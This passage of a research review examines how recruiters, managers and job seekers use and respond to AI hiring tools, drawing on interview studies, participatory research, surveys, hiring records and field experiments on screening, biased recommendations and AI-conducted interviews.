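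Recruiters also made judgements that they didn't turn into numbers. They looked for "polish" in profile photographs, such as a suit or a professional headshot, and used postcodes to guess whether someone lived too far away. A legal recruiter said she wouldn't send even her best candidate to a conservative law firm if their profile had a Black Lives Matter banner. She was probably right about how the firm would react, and the candidate would never hear about the job.

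Six of the 42 recruiters kept strictly to the listed criteria. Some knew too little about the employer to judge who would fit in. One, at a staffing agency, said he "didn't know much about the firm" he was recruiting for. Managers had also given these recruiters strict instructions. Fairness apparently wasn't the recruiters' motive. Fernandez Cruz calls it a paradox of fairness that employers buy software to make the search systematic and then rely on recruiters' expertise to interpret the results. The knowledge that helps a recruiter spot an unusual but excellent candidate also helps her guess whom a prejudiced manager would dislike.

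Fernandez Cruz acknowledges the usual limits of interviews. The embarrassing stories are probably true, but they don't show how often such things happen, since a recruiter may remember one candidate with a political banner and forget fifty she skipped because of a photograph.

Recruiters in Finland described similar judgements. For *Considerations on Human-AI Collaboration in Knowledge Work* (2024), Ala-Luopa, Koivunen and colleagues interviewed 15 recruitment experts between December 2020 and February 2021. The study didn't require experience with AI, so many of them had to talk about what they expected from it. Several thought their unwritten knowledge of an organisation helped them judge a candidate's cultural fit. They also knew about hidden biases and tried to challenge managers' assumptions, but one said outside recruiters deliver what the client asks for and "cannot fix the system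 from this position."

### Who has the final say?

Recruiters have long insisted that a person should make the decision. In *Finding the Magic Sauce* (2023), a study of recruiters and job seekers, one recruiter said the recruiter or manager needs "that final say", and others were uncomfortable relying on software alone.

Recruiters' final say matters less if the software has already narrowed the choice. An HR analyst at a company that screened applicants with pymetrics' games told Li and colleagues that candidates in the bottom tier rarely got a review. This supports the assumption Bommasani and colleagues made when they counted a missing recommendation from pymetrics as a rejection, though it is one person's account of one employer. A talent acquisition manager based his cutoff on how many people had completed the assessment and how their scores were spread, so it depended on who else had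 applied, as at MultiCo. An HR consultant trained in psychology objected to using such scores as a hard cutoff at all.

People could still overrule the procedure when they cared enough. The recruiter who had filled his search results with Google employees found that highly skilled candidates resented his company's required assessment. He skipped it for one of them and asked the questions himself, and he called that man the best hire he ever made. But he was judging his own decision to break the rule, and he didn't describe any exceptions that turned out badly.

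Surati and colleagues interviewed 22 American recruiters between September and December 2025. The recruiters overwhelmingly felt that they alone controlled their hiring decisions. "I'm the deciding factor, right?" one said. But the software was by then doing more than scoring. Generative AI was writing much of the material they based their decisions on, from the rubric (the list of criteria for marking candidates) to the interview summaries. Surati and colleagues call it an "invisible architect" because recruiters regarded each of these tasks as low-level help and didn't notice their combined effect.

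The director of recruitment whose team builds its rubrics with Gemini said they don't have to do "too much beyond that". He also said his team doesn't use AI for any real hiring decisions. Another recruiter puts an AI summary of each interview in the candidate's file for the hiring manager. The full transcript is there too, but he said people very rarely check it. If the summary leaves out a candidate's best answer, the manager will probably never know.

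The same director said his team had used an AI-written rubric without reviewing it. The interviewers later asked him whether they should have covered one of its items, and he told them it shouldn't have been there. Nobody had noticed the item because it was seventh on the list. Surati and colleagues report that it led to inappropriate rankings of candidates.

The recruiter whose AI agent approves 15% of applicants said she still felt in control because she was responsible and the bot did only what she told it to do. But being responsible for a decision is different from controlling it. Although she would have to answer for a bad hire, she won't find out that the agent turned down an excellent applicant unless she looks through the other 85%.

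Her case also exposes a gap in the study's catalogue of AI functions. Surati and colleagues list AI-led screening and candidate filtering among the functions that no participant explicitly mentioned using, yet she described an agent that screens applicants, and another recruiter described a filter that removes them. The catalogue probably missed these tools because it covers only products in regular use elsewhere. The agent came from a service she didn't name, and the filter was internal to the other recruiter's office. Listing well-known products may therefore miss some of the most consequential uses of AI.

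The idea of an invisible architect convincingly describes where AI's text goes, but the interviews can't show how much that text changes who gets hired. Recruiters presumably copied old job advertisements and borrowed interview questions before ChatGPT existed, and not always thoughtfully. To measure the difference AI makes, a researcher would have to compare its first draft with the recruiter's final version, then observe the meeting where managers apply the rubric. Experiments can show how far people follow an AI's recommendation, but they don't measure the influence of a rubric, which doesn't recommend a candidate.

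This also makes the tools harder to regulate and test. Surati and colleagues point out that European data protection law gives people rights against decisions based solely on automated processing. A recruiter who chooses between two AI summaries has still made a human decision. An auditor also can't calculate an impact ratio for a list of interview questions, because nobody passes or fails until a person uses the list.

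### Pressure to use AI

Many of these recruiters hadn't freely chosen to use generative AI. One said her company had set a goal for the following year of using AI to be more productive, and that every department had to look for ways to do so. Another said the company was asking them to use it. A third expected companies that didn't use AI to fail.

Some of the pressure came from colleagues. A chief executive described a coworker who said the team needed ChatGPT and wanted to know when the firm's account would go live. The executive questioned that need, telling the researchers, "I have to ask, do you?"

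Because the study accepted only people who had used generative AI in hiring, it can't show how many recruiters successfully resist this pressure. Li and colleagues heard about some resistance in 2020. A vice-president at a large company told them that recruiters strongly opposed a screening chatbot, partly because it asked the same questions they did. She said they felt threatened. The recruiters, who weren't in the sample, might have explained their opposition differently.

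Recruiters told Surati and colleagues that AI had made applying so easy that people no longer asked themselves whether they were qualified. One wondered why a salesperson would apply to be a content editor. Recruiters used AI themselves to get through the extra applications. A résumé that matched the advertisement perfectly used to excite them, but now it made them suspicious, and they looked for signs of ChatGPT. One recruiter treated words in bold as a "yellow flag".

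Nobody tested whether the recruiters could tell when a CV was written with ChatGPT. People put words in bold long before ChatGPT, and a careful applicant or a paid résumé writer can also follow an advertisement closely. Privacy International found that two screening products gave higher scores to CVs written with ChatGPT, so using it could help applicants get past the software but count against them with the recruiter.

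Some recruiters fell back on "gut instinct" or "vibe checks" when they stopped trusting the documents. Several also thought their sense of a company's culture was the one thing AI couldn't replace. One recognised the danger, saying her bias was "so imbued in all of our hiring". Surati and colleagues suggest that AI may increase bias by driving recruiters back to their instincts. Many recruiters, however, see AI as a way to reduce bias. The chief executive, for example, hadn't wanted to hire an applicant whom someone on her team already knew, but changed her mind after ChatGPT shortlisted the applicant and the applicant did well on the take-home tests.

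The suggestion that recruiters now rely more on cultural fit is reasonable, but the interviews are weak evidence for it. Fernandez Cruz's recruiters and the Finnish experts were already judging cultural fit in 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT, as were the elite firms that Rivera studied. Recruiters may be relying on it more, or they may just be more willing to defend it now that they can compare themselves with a machine.

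### Are recruiters losing their skills?

Surati and colleagues also warn of deskilling, in which recruiters lose skills because software does the work for them. Several participants described something similar. The chief executive no longer wanted to read résumés by hand, which he or she compared to reading a book. A recruiter who pastes job descriptions into ChatGPT to get screening questions said she would know far more if somebody trained her in the technology the jobs involve. Without that training, she felt she was "just reading from a prompter". Another recruiter, with a year's experience, was trying to rely less on ChatGPT because she wanted to be able to do her job without it.

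A recruiter who started work in 2024 with ChatGPT open may never have learned to write a Boolean string, so "losing" skills may be the wrong description for her. Her employer still has a problem, but she needs somebody to teach her, whereas some practice may be enough for a veteran whose skills have declined.

Recruiters also gained skills. One had ChatGPT write complicated Excel formulas for her and explain why they failed, and she can now do a common kind of lookup by herself. Li and colleagues similarly found in 2020 that recruiters used search tools to learn the vocabulary of unfamiliar jobs.

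The interviewers asked participants whether they had lost any skills by relying on AI, and framed the question to make it feel normal to say yes. This was a sensible way to get past embarrassment, but it may also have prompted some people to agree. Nobody compared the same recruiter's work before and after she adopted AI, or watched her work without it. A researcher on site could watch recruiters work when the software goes down, or could ask some recruiters to write a search string for a vacancy with ChatGPT and others to write one for the same vacancy without it, then compare the candidates each string finds.

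Surati and colleagues recommend deliberately slowing recruiters down, such as by having them explain why they favour a candidate before they see the AI's output. This should help their judgement, but a recruiter with hundreds of applications and a target to meet will be tempted to type anything to get past this step.

### How much time the tools save

The recruiters disagreed about how much AI helped them. One claimed it saved 60% of the day, and another said it helped "massively". Others described gains that disappeared on closer inspection. The recruiter with a year's experience sometimes spent so long writing a two-paragraph prompt that she could have done the task herself. Another still ran Boolean searches by hand because they produced better candidates. A third found that ChatGPT often wrote poor search strings, but tended to try it again later instead of fixing them. These interviews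 ended in December 2025, so complaints about output quality may already be out of date.

Time saved on one task can also be lost on another. A director of recruitment called it a "time suck" to investigate whether applicants were real people. Some agency recruiters used AI to make candidates' résumés more presentable, which helped the recruiters meet their targets but annoyed employers when candidates were less impressive in interviews than on paper.

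Surati and colleagues conclude that AI has brought only marginal gains in efficiency, and that recruiters are ending up with worse candidates and higher turnover. The evidence for marginal gains is mixed but reasonable. The claim about worse hires is much weaker, because every quotation about placements, sales and turnover in that part of the paper comes from the same recruiter. She may be right that people are getting jobs they can't do, but turnover also depends on pay, managers and the labour market, and she sees only the jobs she fills.

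Li and colleagues' participants had been more positive about efficiency in 2020, especially where thousands of people applied for identical jobs. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because software that scores 5,000 call-centre applicants replaces many telephone interviews, whereas ChatGPT saves a recruiter a few minutes on each email or summary, and she may spend those minutes checking the output. Even in 2020, the savings depended on applicants' cooperation. The president of one recruitment firm gave up on an assessment tool because so many candidates failed to complete it that she was spending her time sending reminders.

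## How do applicants understand automated hiring?

The applicants who ignored those reminders may have had good reasons, but Li and colleagues heard only the recruiter's side. Similarly, an ethnographer in a recruiter's office can see who opens an applicant's file, but the applicant isn't there and has no reason to visit after being rejected. Applicants can also tell a researcher little about the software, because they seldom know which tool assessed them, or whether one did.

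The applicant who scored 71 on the call-centre games passed the cutoff at the first office, but the recruiter stopped reading applications before reaching hers. She receives only a standard rejection. She may well blame the games, because they were the strangest part of the process, and play them differently at the next company. If a researcher interviewed her, she would sincerely give the same mistaken explanation.

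It is also hard to find people whose job search failed. For *Finding the Magic Sauce*, researchers interviewed eight job seekers in the technology industry, found through industry connections, LinkedIn and personal contacts. The paper lists a current job for all eight, and their searches had lasted one to five months. They worried about losing human contact and wanted a more equal relationship with employers. Someone who had given up after searching for two years might have had other worries.

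To reach a wider range of applicants, researchers have involved them in running a study, read what they write to each other online, and surveyed large numbers of them.

### Research with 167 job seekers

In participatory research, the people affected by a problem help run the inquiry, for example by choosing questions or checking conclusions. FINDHR, an EU-funded project on discrimination in algorithmic hiring that ended in January 2026, took this approach with 167 people at increased risk of discrimination. They lived in Albania, Bulgaria, Germany, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands and Serbia. WIDE+, a feminist organisation, coordinated the work. According to its *Participatory Action Research in Europe around Algorithmic Tools in Hiring Processes* (2026), local associations ran the sessions and collected survey answers.

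The participants differed a good deal between countries. WIDE+'s *Increasing Transparency to reduce Discrimination in AI assisted Hiring* (2025) describes group discussions in Greece with former prisoners, homeless people, migrants, refugees, Roma and people aged 56 to 65, and with professionals. In Berlin, impactmania, which ran the German sessions, looked for women who had applied for jobs online after a career gap or career change. It offered them a stipend for a three-hour focus group, and later a workshop on how the tools work.

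The plan was for participants to review the preliminary report and its recommendations, which ordinary focus groups rarely do. Participants seem to have had less say at the start, since the universities and other project partners helped write the script and survey questions.

AlgorithmWatch's *Project “FINDHR”* (2022, updated 2025) summarises accounts from applicants, many of whom had sent numerous applications for jobs they were qualified for and received only automated rejections, often outside working hours. They felt powerless, and the timing suggested that no human had looked at their applications. Some had changed their names, or the spelling, to seem "more Western". Others had retouched their photographs to look older or younger, or played down their experience so that a filter wouldn't reject them as overqualified. WIDE+ (2024) says online applicants are encouraged to "fit the box".

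In Greece, the job seekers and the professionals strongly preferred face-to-face recruitment. They wanted an explanation of the result, including what part the AI had played. A large majority of the job seekers also wanted programmes to help people understand online interview algorithms and adapt to them.

A rejection at two in the morning is weak evidence that nobody read the application. A recruiter may have clicked "reject" the previous afternoon and the system sent the email overnight. Or a fixed rule may have rejected everyone without a driving licence, with no AI involved. Neither the participants nor the researchers could tell these cases apart. But people are much more reliable about what they did to their own CVs, so their reports of changing names and photographs deserve more weight.

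The sessions covered traditional hiring too, and participants described discrimination by people as well as by software, so it's hard to say how much of their experience was due to algorithms. Participants were also chosen because they were likely to face discrimination, so the findings can't show how often applicants in general change their names.

### Trading tips about HireVue

Researchers can study applicants' views without prompting them by reading what applicants tell each other. In *Automated hiring platforms as mythmaking machines and their symbolic economy*, Grenier and Chartier-Edwards (2024) studied online discussion of HireVue, which sells video interviews and game-based tests. In February 2023 they collected 139 Reddit posts that mentioned the company, 16 YouTube videos by self-described HR experts, and pages from HireVue's website. They read the forums without taking part.

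Many posters found it dehumanising to answer questions alone in front of a webcam, and one objected that "interviewing is a two-way street". They also disagreed about basic facts. Some thought the camera kept recording between answers. Some thought no recruiter ever watched the videos and that only the game scores counted. A HireVue representative replied to four posts, offering support, and then stopped replying.

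Applicants shared tips to make up for what they didn't know. One was to extract the questions from the web browser in advance, and people had published code for doing this. Another was to minimise the app to stall the timer. Applicants were also advised to sound "super excited", and several threads discussed what colour to wear. The YouTube experts recommended better lights and microphones, though some admitted that they didn't know how the platform worked. Someone who had asked for help might come back after the interview to give it.

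Grenier and Chartier-Edwards call this a symbolic economy, in which people trade dubious information hoping to gain some control over the process. They argue that almost all the claims they found about the technology were baseless, because nobody can explain what happens inside a neural network, the kind of machine learning they assume HireVue uses. This goes too far, because an applicant who manages to read the questions early has tested the trick herself, and two applicants can compare notes to see whether they got the same questions. The paper itself relies on applicants' reports of recycled questions to dispute HireVue's claim to offer a tailored service. The posters had much less basis for their claims about what the software rewarded, because they saw neither their own scores nor anyone else's.

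It is also hard to generalise from the anger, because all but eight of the 139 posts came from r/recruitinghell, a forum for complaints about recruiting. (A footnote gives slightly different counts.) The researchers also had to take people's word that they had done a HireVue interview. Such a forum is still a good place to find out which rumours are circulating.

### What employers tell applicants

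The BIAS project surveyed a much larger group about AI in hiring and at work. *Transparency in the datafied workplace* (Rigotti, Alves Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) reports 4,317 valid responses from the EU, Iceland, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey. Its main results use the 4,024 responses collected from a paid online panel in November 2023. The other 293 came from an earlier round with a rather different mix of people.

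Asked whether they had been informed about AI when interacting with it, 45.7% of respondents said yes, 27.2% said no and 27.1% couldn't remember. According to the paper, 86% of those who had been informed had encountered AI only at work and 14% only in recruiting, partly because the workplace group was much larger. Adjusted for group size, the paper's figures imply that about 22% of people who met AI only in recruiting were informed, compared with about 54% of those who met it only at work.

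The same correction removes an apparent effect of age. The paper suggests that generations may differ in how they recall such notices, noting that 87% of the informed respondents were under 40. But 86% of the whole sample was also under 40.

Respondents who had been informed mostly learned about the purpose of the AI, and much less often about their rights:

| What they were told | Share of those informed |
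|---|---|
| Why the organisation used AI | 71% |
| How it would use their personal data | 61% |
| How the AI worked | 48% |
| That they could ask for more information | 23% |
| That they could object to fully automated processing | 19% |

Most of them heard before the interaction rather than after. When asked separately whether people could opt out, 37% of those who answered said yes, 28% said no, 21% said sometimes, and the rest couldn't remember.

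These figures measure what people noticed and remembered. If an employer never mentions its screening software, applicants may not know it was used, so the survey probably misses many of the least informed people. Others may have clicked past a notice and forgotten it. The researchers deliberately gave no definition of AI, and some respondents only realised they had encountered it after seeing examples. The sample was also young, and 71.5% of those who stated their education had a degree, so the survey probably reached few people like the participants in Greece.

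Rigotti and colleagues also asked which topics the AI had raised. People who had encountered AI only in recruiting reported an average of about 3.75 of ten ordinary topics, such as age and education, compared with 2.5 for those who had encountered it only at work. In the abstract, they write that recruiting tools collect more data "particularly on sensitive topics", but their results show an average of about one sensitive topic out of ten in both settings. Gender accounts for nearly half of that average, although the paper defines "sensitive" using the special categories in EU data protection law, which don't include gender.

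People who considered themselves part of a minority tended to report more sensitive questions. The difference appeared mainly at work, and for recruiting alone it was small enough to be chance. The researchers think it more likely that everyone gets the same questions and some people have more reason to remember them than that the software questions minorities more closely. A woman who has taken time off to care for children, for example, may remember a question about family that a male applicant forgets.

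That is plausible, but one of their reasons is weak. They point out that asking different groups different questions would risk breaking discrimination law, but employers do sometimes break it. Minority respondents may also have applied to different employers, which used different forms. A researcher would need to see the forms to settle the matter.

### How beliefs change the data

Applicants have long adapted to the way employers choose. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ notes that a coaching industry grew up around psychometric tests, and that candidates learned to give structured answers when competency-based interviews became common. More recently, WIDE+ (2025) and impactmania published a manual that came out of FINDHR's sessions, on reshaping a CV for AI screening so that it will "score better". This could help people who can't afford a coach. It is also changing the behaviour the project studied,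 so a researcher who interviews job seekers today may hear FINDHR's own advice repeated.

Suppose a screening tool counts how many of an advertisement's ten key terms appear in a CV. One applicant has eight of the skills but describes them in her own words, so her CV matches only four terms. Another has five of the skills but has read a guide to such tools, and his CV matches nine. The score therefore partly measures knowledge of the tool. If the employer later trains a new model on the people it hired, that knowledge will look like talent in the training data.

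Name changes can also mislead auditors. A tool that passes 60% of applicants with German names but only 30% of equally qualified applicants with Turkish names has an impact ratio of 0.5. If 70 out of 100 Turkish applicants adopt German-sounding names, 42 of them pass, along with 9 of the other 30. An auditor who asks applicants about their background will then find that 51% of the Turkish group passed, for a ratio of 0.85. This satisfies the four-fifths rule, even though the tool has not changed.

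Applicants who withdraw also distort the figures. If older people close the browser when they see the computer games, they have no score, and an impact ratio based on completed games leaves them out. FINDHR's own test data may also contain some of these adaptations, because the project built artificial CVs from 1,100 donated ones, and some donors had probably already rewritten theirs with a filter in mind.

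When applicants adapt, employers can also respond with more screening. WIDE+'s *Jobseekers and recruiters came together to tackle barriers to non-discriminative AI-assisted hiring* (2026) reports that participants described a "race to the bottom" at a July 2026 meeting in Berlin of more than 25 job seekers, recruiters, developers and others. Recruiters use AI to cope with the volume of applications, and job seekers use AI to send more of them. The summary attributes each person's lower chances to the recruiters' tools. But screening software doesn't reduce the number of jobs, so the extra applications are a better explanation for the lower odds of each application succeeding.

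### Smiling at software that isn't looking

Applicants' beliefs about hiring software can change what they do even when those beliefs are wrong. HireVue used to analyse applicants' faces but dropped AI video analysis after public criticism, and its chief executive said in January 2021 that the feature "wasn't worth the concern". Yet one of the posts that Grenier and Chartier-Edwards collected two years later claimed that HireVue's AI favours "people with more clear-cut facial expressions". Most of the YouTube experts were still exploiting applicants' fear of video analysis. The paper doesn't date the individual posts, and some may have been correct when people wrote them, but applicants could still find them in 2023.

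If an applicant follows the advice and smiles broadly through every answer, no software scores the smile, but a recruiter who watches the recording may find her insincere. If she decides she can't perform like that and never records the interview, the employer loses an applicant over a feature that no longer exists. Nobody has measured how often either happens. The forum posts show that the advice was circulating, but testing whether facial expressions affect the score would require submitting the same answers with different expressions. Judging by Privacy International's results, the belief that software rewards a CV that echoes the advertisement would probably pass a similar test.

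## Does what people do with the scores change who gets hired?

A recruiter who moves a cutoff, or an applicant who smiles for software that doesn't analyze facial expressions, may not change who gets hired. Few field studies can show whether they do, because few counted outcomes. Hiring records and experiments, which include outcomes, show that people can change who gets hired a great deal, and can even undo what the employer bought the software to achieve.

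### How managers narrowed the algorithm's list

The best evidence from a real employer comes from *After the algorithms* (Bursell and Roumbanis, 2024), which compared traditional and algorithmic recruitment at one of Sweden's largest food retailers while it was moving from the first to the second. The study used two large datasets, one of employment records and one of job applications. The company hoped algorithmic recruitment would make its staff more diverse, but it made them less diverse, mainly because of how managers and the algorithm interacted rather than because of bias in the algorithm.

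In Nordic Labour Journal's *AI in recruitment*, Bursell explained how the procedure worked. The magazine gives the study a different title, but it is almost certainly the same one. The applicants, who mostly wanted checkout and warehouse jobs, answered questions about mandatory requirements and took a personality test, sometimes followed by a problem-solving test. The algorithm calculated how well each person met the requirements and listed the qualified ones. Managers chose whom to interview from that list.

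Researchers can compare a group's share of the applications, the list and the interviews. If the share falls between the applications and the list, the tests or the algorithm are responsible, and if it falls between the list and the interviews, the managers are. People with non-European-sounding names made it onto the list in proportion to their share of applications, with test results no worse than anyone else's, but managers then rejected a disproportionate number of them. Managers invited women to interviews in proportion to their numbers on the list.

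An audit of the algorithm would miss any disparity that arises when managers choose whom to interview. For example, suppose 1,000 people apply, 200 of them with non-European-sounding names, and the algorithm lists 100 people, including 20 of the 200. It has passed 10% of each group, so its impact ratio is 1.0. Managers then interview 30 people from the list, three of whom have non-European-sounding names. They have picked 15% of the listed applicants with such names and 34% of the other listed applicants, so the impact ratio for their part of the process is 0.44.

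Managers could have practised this kind of discrimination without any software. But Bursell also compared these results with the traditional process and found, surprisingly, that managers who controlled the whole process had produced a more diverse group than managers who only chose from the algorithm's list.

Bursell and Roumbanis analyse the managers' response using the concept of meta-algorithmic judgment, which roughly means a person's judgement about an algorithm's judgement. Roumbanis (2025), in *On the present-future impact of AI technologies on personnel selection*, uses it to describe how experts now have to deal with an algorithm's assessment before making their own decision. While a manager with a pile of applications asks who would be good at the job, a manager with a list has to decide what being on it means. If she concludes that everyone on the list is qualified, she may feel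 free to choose by other criteria, such as whose name sounds familiar.

That last step is a guess, since the study used only numerical data and doesn't identify the managers' reasons. Bursell thinks managers may have had their own ways of creating diversity under the traditional process, even if these weren't the most meritocratic. The shops or jobs that switched to the algorithm may also have differed from the others, because they weren't chosen at random. The evidence that managers treated people on the list unequally is therefore stronger than the evidence that the list caused the unequal treatment.

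### Why a balanced shortlist can lead to unbalanced hires

Managers can also undo a diversity policy without discriminating. Some employers try to hire more women by putting equal numbers of men and women on the shortlist and leaving the final choice to the manager. Parasurama and Ipeirotis (2025) explain in *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* why this may achieve less than employers hope.

Suppose 700 men and 300 women, equally able on average, apply for programming jobs. An algorithm scores their coding ability, and the employer shortlists the 20 highest-scoring men and the 20 highest-scoring women. The shortlisted men are the top 3% of male applicants, while the shortlisted women are the top 7% of female applicants, so the women on the shortlist have lower scores on average. A manager then hires ten people from the shortlist without considering gender.

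If she values exactly what the algorithm scored, she hires the ten top scorers, the same people she would have hired without the policy. Since 70% of applicants are men, about seven of the ten will be men. If she cares about something unrelated to the score, such as how clearly a candidate explains a problem, the women's lower scores don't matter.

| What the manager values | Men hired | Women hired |
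|---|---|---|
| Exactly what the algorithm scored | 7 | 3 |
| Partly the same thing | about 6 | about 4 |
| Something unrelated to the score | 5 | 5 |

The manager who hires seven men hires exactly 1% of the men who applied and 1% of the women. But she will look sexist, because she takes 35% of the men on the shortlist and 15% of the women, an impact ratio of 0.43. Parasurama and Ipeirotis warn that people who don't understand this may blame managers for a bias they don't have.

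To see how much it matters in practice, they obtained records of 799,108 applicants for 3,608 jobs at eight American technology companies. An average job attracted 233 applicants, and recruiters passed about 36 of them to the first interview. Seven got beyond it, and two received offers.

The records contained decisions but no scores, so the researchers trained one model to predict from a résumé and job description whom the recruiters would pass, and another to predict whom the hiring managers would advance. The two models' scores had an average correlation of 0.43, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement. The researchers then worked out what would happen if shortlists were balanced between men and women in jobs where women were the minority of applicants. Women made up 31% of the applicants for these jobs and would be 50% of the shortlist and 41% of the hires. In engineering,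 they made up 23% of applicants and would be 36% of hires.

These hires are hypothetical. The calculation assumes that managers ignore gender and that a balanced shortlist doesn't change how they judge candidates. Parasurama and Ipeirotis acknowledge that the second assumption may be wrong, because managers might come to think that the women are there only because of the policy. The model of the managers was also only moderately accurate. It would rank a candidate whom a manager had advanced above one whom she hadn't 68% of the time.

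The mechanism is convincing, but the paper probably exaggerates how much it explains why some jobs do better than others. Finance jobs had the highest correlation, 0.49, and engineering jobs had 0.45, so the policy should have worked worse in finance. But women reached 45% of the simulated hires in finance and only 36% in engineering. A simpler explanation is that women made up a much larger share of the applicants in finance.

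The paper proposes shortlisting women and men whom the manager is likely to rate about equally. In simulations, this produced the most women among the hires, with little loss of quality. Quality was simulated too, because the records didn't show how anyone performed at work.

Another, more general argument for software that differs from the manager is that an employer learns nothing from asking a second judge who always agrees with the first. Digix's developers adjusted their CV screener to match recruiters' choices more closely. By this argument, the more closely the screener matched those choices, the less the recruiters' own review could add.

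### Do people correct biased recommendations?

Employers often keep a human in the loop because they assume people will catch the software's mistakes. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) compare human, AI and hybrid recruiting and stress that human oversight is important for reducing bias. But *No Thoughts Just AI*, a 2025 experiment by Wilson, Sim and colleagues (a different team from the Wilson and colleagues who audited pymetrics), suggests that oversight can be very weak. They studied how 528 people recruited online in the United States responded to biased advice.

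Participants had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two of the candidates were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, as signalled by their names and memberships, such as in a Black student association. All were men, and the researchers had checked that these four were about equally qualified. The fifth was clearly unqualified and was there to catch participants who weren't paying attention.

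Participants first chose without any AI. They then saw three sets of recommendations, in random order, that supposedly came from AI but that the researchers had designed. One was neutral, one was moderately biased and one recommended only candidates of one race. To make the moderate bias realistic, the researchers based it on how three real language models had ranked similar résumés. These are the results for high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner and construction manager:

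| Recommendations | Estimated chance of choosing more white than non-white candidates |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Neutral | 49% |
| Moderately favoured white candidates | 75% |
| Only white candidates | 90% |
| Moderately favoured non-white candidates | 25% |
| Only non-white candidates | 9% |

With moderate bias, participants chose white candidates at almost exactly the rate the recommendations did. They departed a little from the most extreme advice.

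The 90% figure makes the effect look larger than it is. Participants had to choose three people, and the researchers discarded every trial in which someone picked the unqualified candidate. Each remaining trial therefore included at least one interview for a candidate of each race, and "more white" meant two white candidates and one other. From these figures, when the AI recommended only white candidates, a white candidate had about a 95% chance of being chosen and a non-white candidate about 55%. The impact ratio is still about 0.58, among people who showed no significant preference when choosing by themselves.

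Participants' opinions of the AI's advice poorly predicted how much they followed it. Those who called its recommendations unimportant changed their choices by only 4% on average when the AI's extreme bias matched common racial stereotypes about job status, but by 49% when it contradicted those stereotypes. The recruiters who told interviewers that they had sole control over their own decisions may also have been mistaken.

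The researchers also tried a possible remedy, having some participants take a test of unconscious associations between race and status before reading any résumés. The paper reports that this could make people 13% more likely to choose candidates who went against the stereotype, but none of the individual comparisons behind that figure was statistically significant, so an employer shouldn't expect much from the test.

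Most participants weren't professional recruiters, although those with more hiring experience didn't appear to resist the advice any better. A bigger difference from real hiring is that the four candidates were deliberately made almost interchangeable. Participants had four minutes and no good reason to prefer anyone, so following the recommendation was an easy way to finish the task. A recruiter who sees real differences between candidates and has to answer to the new employee's manager would probably follow it less closely.

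This may also explain why the Swedish managers behaved so differently. Participants in the experiment were told which individuals to choose, and they passed on the software's bias. The retailer's managers chose from the algorithm's list of qualified people, and they added bias of their own.

### What happens when software conducts the interview

Software can affect a hiring decision without recommending anyone. AI-written interview summaries may do this. Two groups of economists and business researchers have measured something close to this effect by having AI interview real applicants while people still made the decisions.

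*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) reports the larger trial, which had 70,000 applicants. The researchers worked with the recruiting firm PSG Global Solutions, which was filling customer service jobs. According to the trial's registration, *Voice AI and Job Interviews* (2025), the applicants had already passed an initial screening. The researchers randomly assigned them to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. In all three groups, human recruiters assessed the interview and a standardised test and decided whom to hire.

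Random assignment made the groups alike apart from who conducted the interview. Applicants interviewed by AI were 12% more likely to receive an offer, which means 112 offers for every 100 that the same number of human interviews would have produced. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports that they were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to be there after 30 days. It says that, among people who started, those interviewed by AI were 6% more likely to stay, but the 18% and 17% figures imply that starters in both groups were about equally likely to stay. Either way, the extra hires didn't leave noticeably sooner, and Jabarian and Henkel found no decline in productivity.

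Most of the firm's recruiters had expected the AI to do no better than people, and about 60% had predicted worse interviews. The transcripts suggest they were wrong because the AI's interviews were more consistent from one applicant to the next, while still responding to what each person said, and collected more information relevant to the job. Some of the variation between human interviewers was just noise for the recruiter who had to decide. When applicants could choose, about 80% picked the AI, possibly because it was available at any time.

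The trial shows that similar recruiters make different decisions when they get different material. It doesn't show how much their judgement contributed, because it had no group in which software made the decision or recruiters had to follow a fixed rule.

In *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) came closer to isolating what recruiters do with AI's output. They ran two experiments at micro1, a recruitment platform whose AI interviews applicants for 30 to 40 minutes and writes a report rating their skills. Two of the four authors are affiliated with micro1.

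In the first experiment, 1,108 applicants for four technical jobs completed the AI interview, and the researchers then randomly divided them between two groups of recruiters. One group saw résumés and an automated résumé score, while the other also saw the AI's report. Both groups drew up shortlists, and hiring managers interviewed the shortlisted candidates without knowing which group had chosen them.

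Candidates chosen with the report passed the final interview 46% of the time, compared with 29% of those chosen without it. Recruiters who had the report picked people with somewhat lower résumé scores but much better skill ratings, so they were clearly using it. The gain is uncertain because only 140 people reached the shortlists. With a standard error of 8.5 percentage points, the true difference could plausibly be from about 1 to 34 points.

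Each recruiter also worked in only one group. If the recruiters who got the reports were better at their jobs, some of the gain came from their skill rather than the reports. Aka and colleagues point out that, even without that problem, they couldn't separate the effect of what the report contained from the effect of how recruiters responded to it. An excellent report that recruiters partly ignored could produce the same shortlist as a mediocre one that they followed closely.

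The other experiment tested the whole process on 34,493 applicants for one junior engineering job. The researchers randomly assigned about 70% of them to start with the AI interview and sent the rest straight to a recruiter. Recruiters shortlisted 35 people from each group. Of those shortlisted, 54% from the AI group passed the final interview, compared with 34% from the other group. With so few finalists, the unadjusted difference could be due to chance, although that looks less likely after the researchers account for differences between the candidates.

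Only a quarter of the people invited to the AI interview completed it. The researchers estimate that the firm would have saved about 78 hours of recruiters' time, but applicants spent around 4,170 hours talking to the software, about 53 hours for each hour saved. Applicants in Jabarian and Henkel's trial were much happier to talk to an AI, but their alternative was an interview with a person, whereas applicants at micro1 would otherwise have only sent a résumé.

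Women were about 1.5 percentage points more likely than men to drop out. In a trial that Aka and colleagues cite, Avery and colleagues found a much larger effect among about 3,000 applicants for American technology jobs. Requiring a recorded interview that AI would evaluate cut the share who continued with their application by about 53%, and it discouraged women and the most qualified applicants more than others.

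### Knowing what to count

Records and experiments can settle some disagreements that an observer can only describe. Managers at MultiCo objected when a game score took precedence over what they knew about a candidate. A 2017 study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li, also cited by Aka and colleagues, found that managers who overrode a job test hired people who stayed for less time than those the test would have selected. The sales manager who fought for his intern could still have been right about that intern, but the study is a good reason not to assume that managers' exceptions generally improve hiring.

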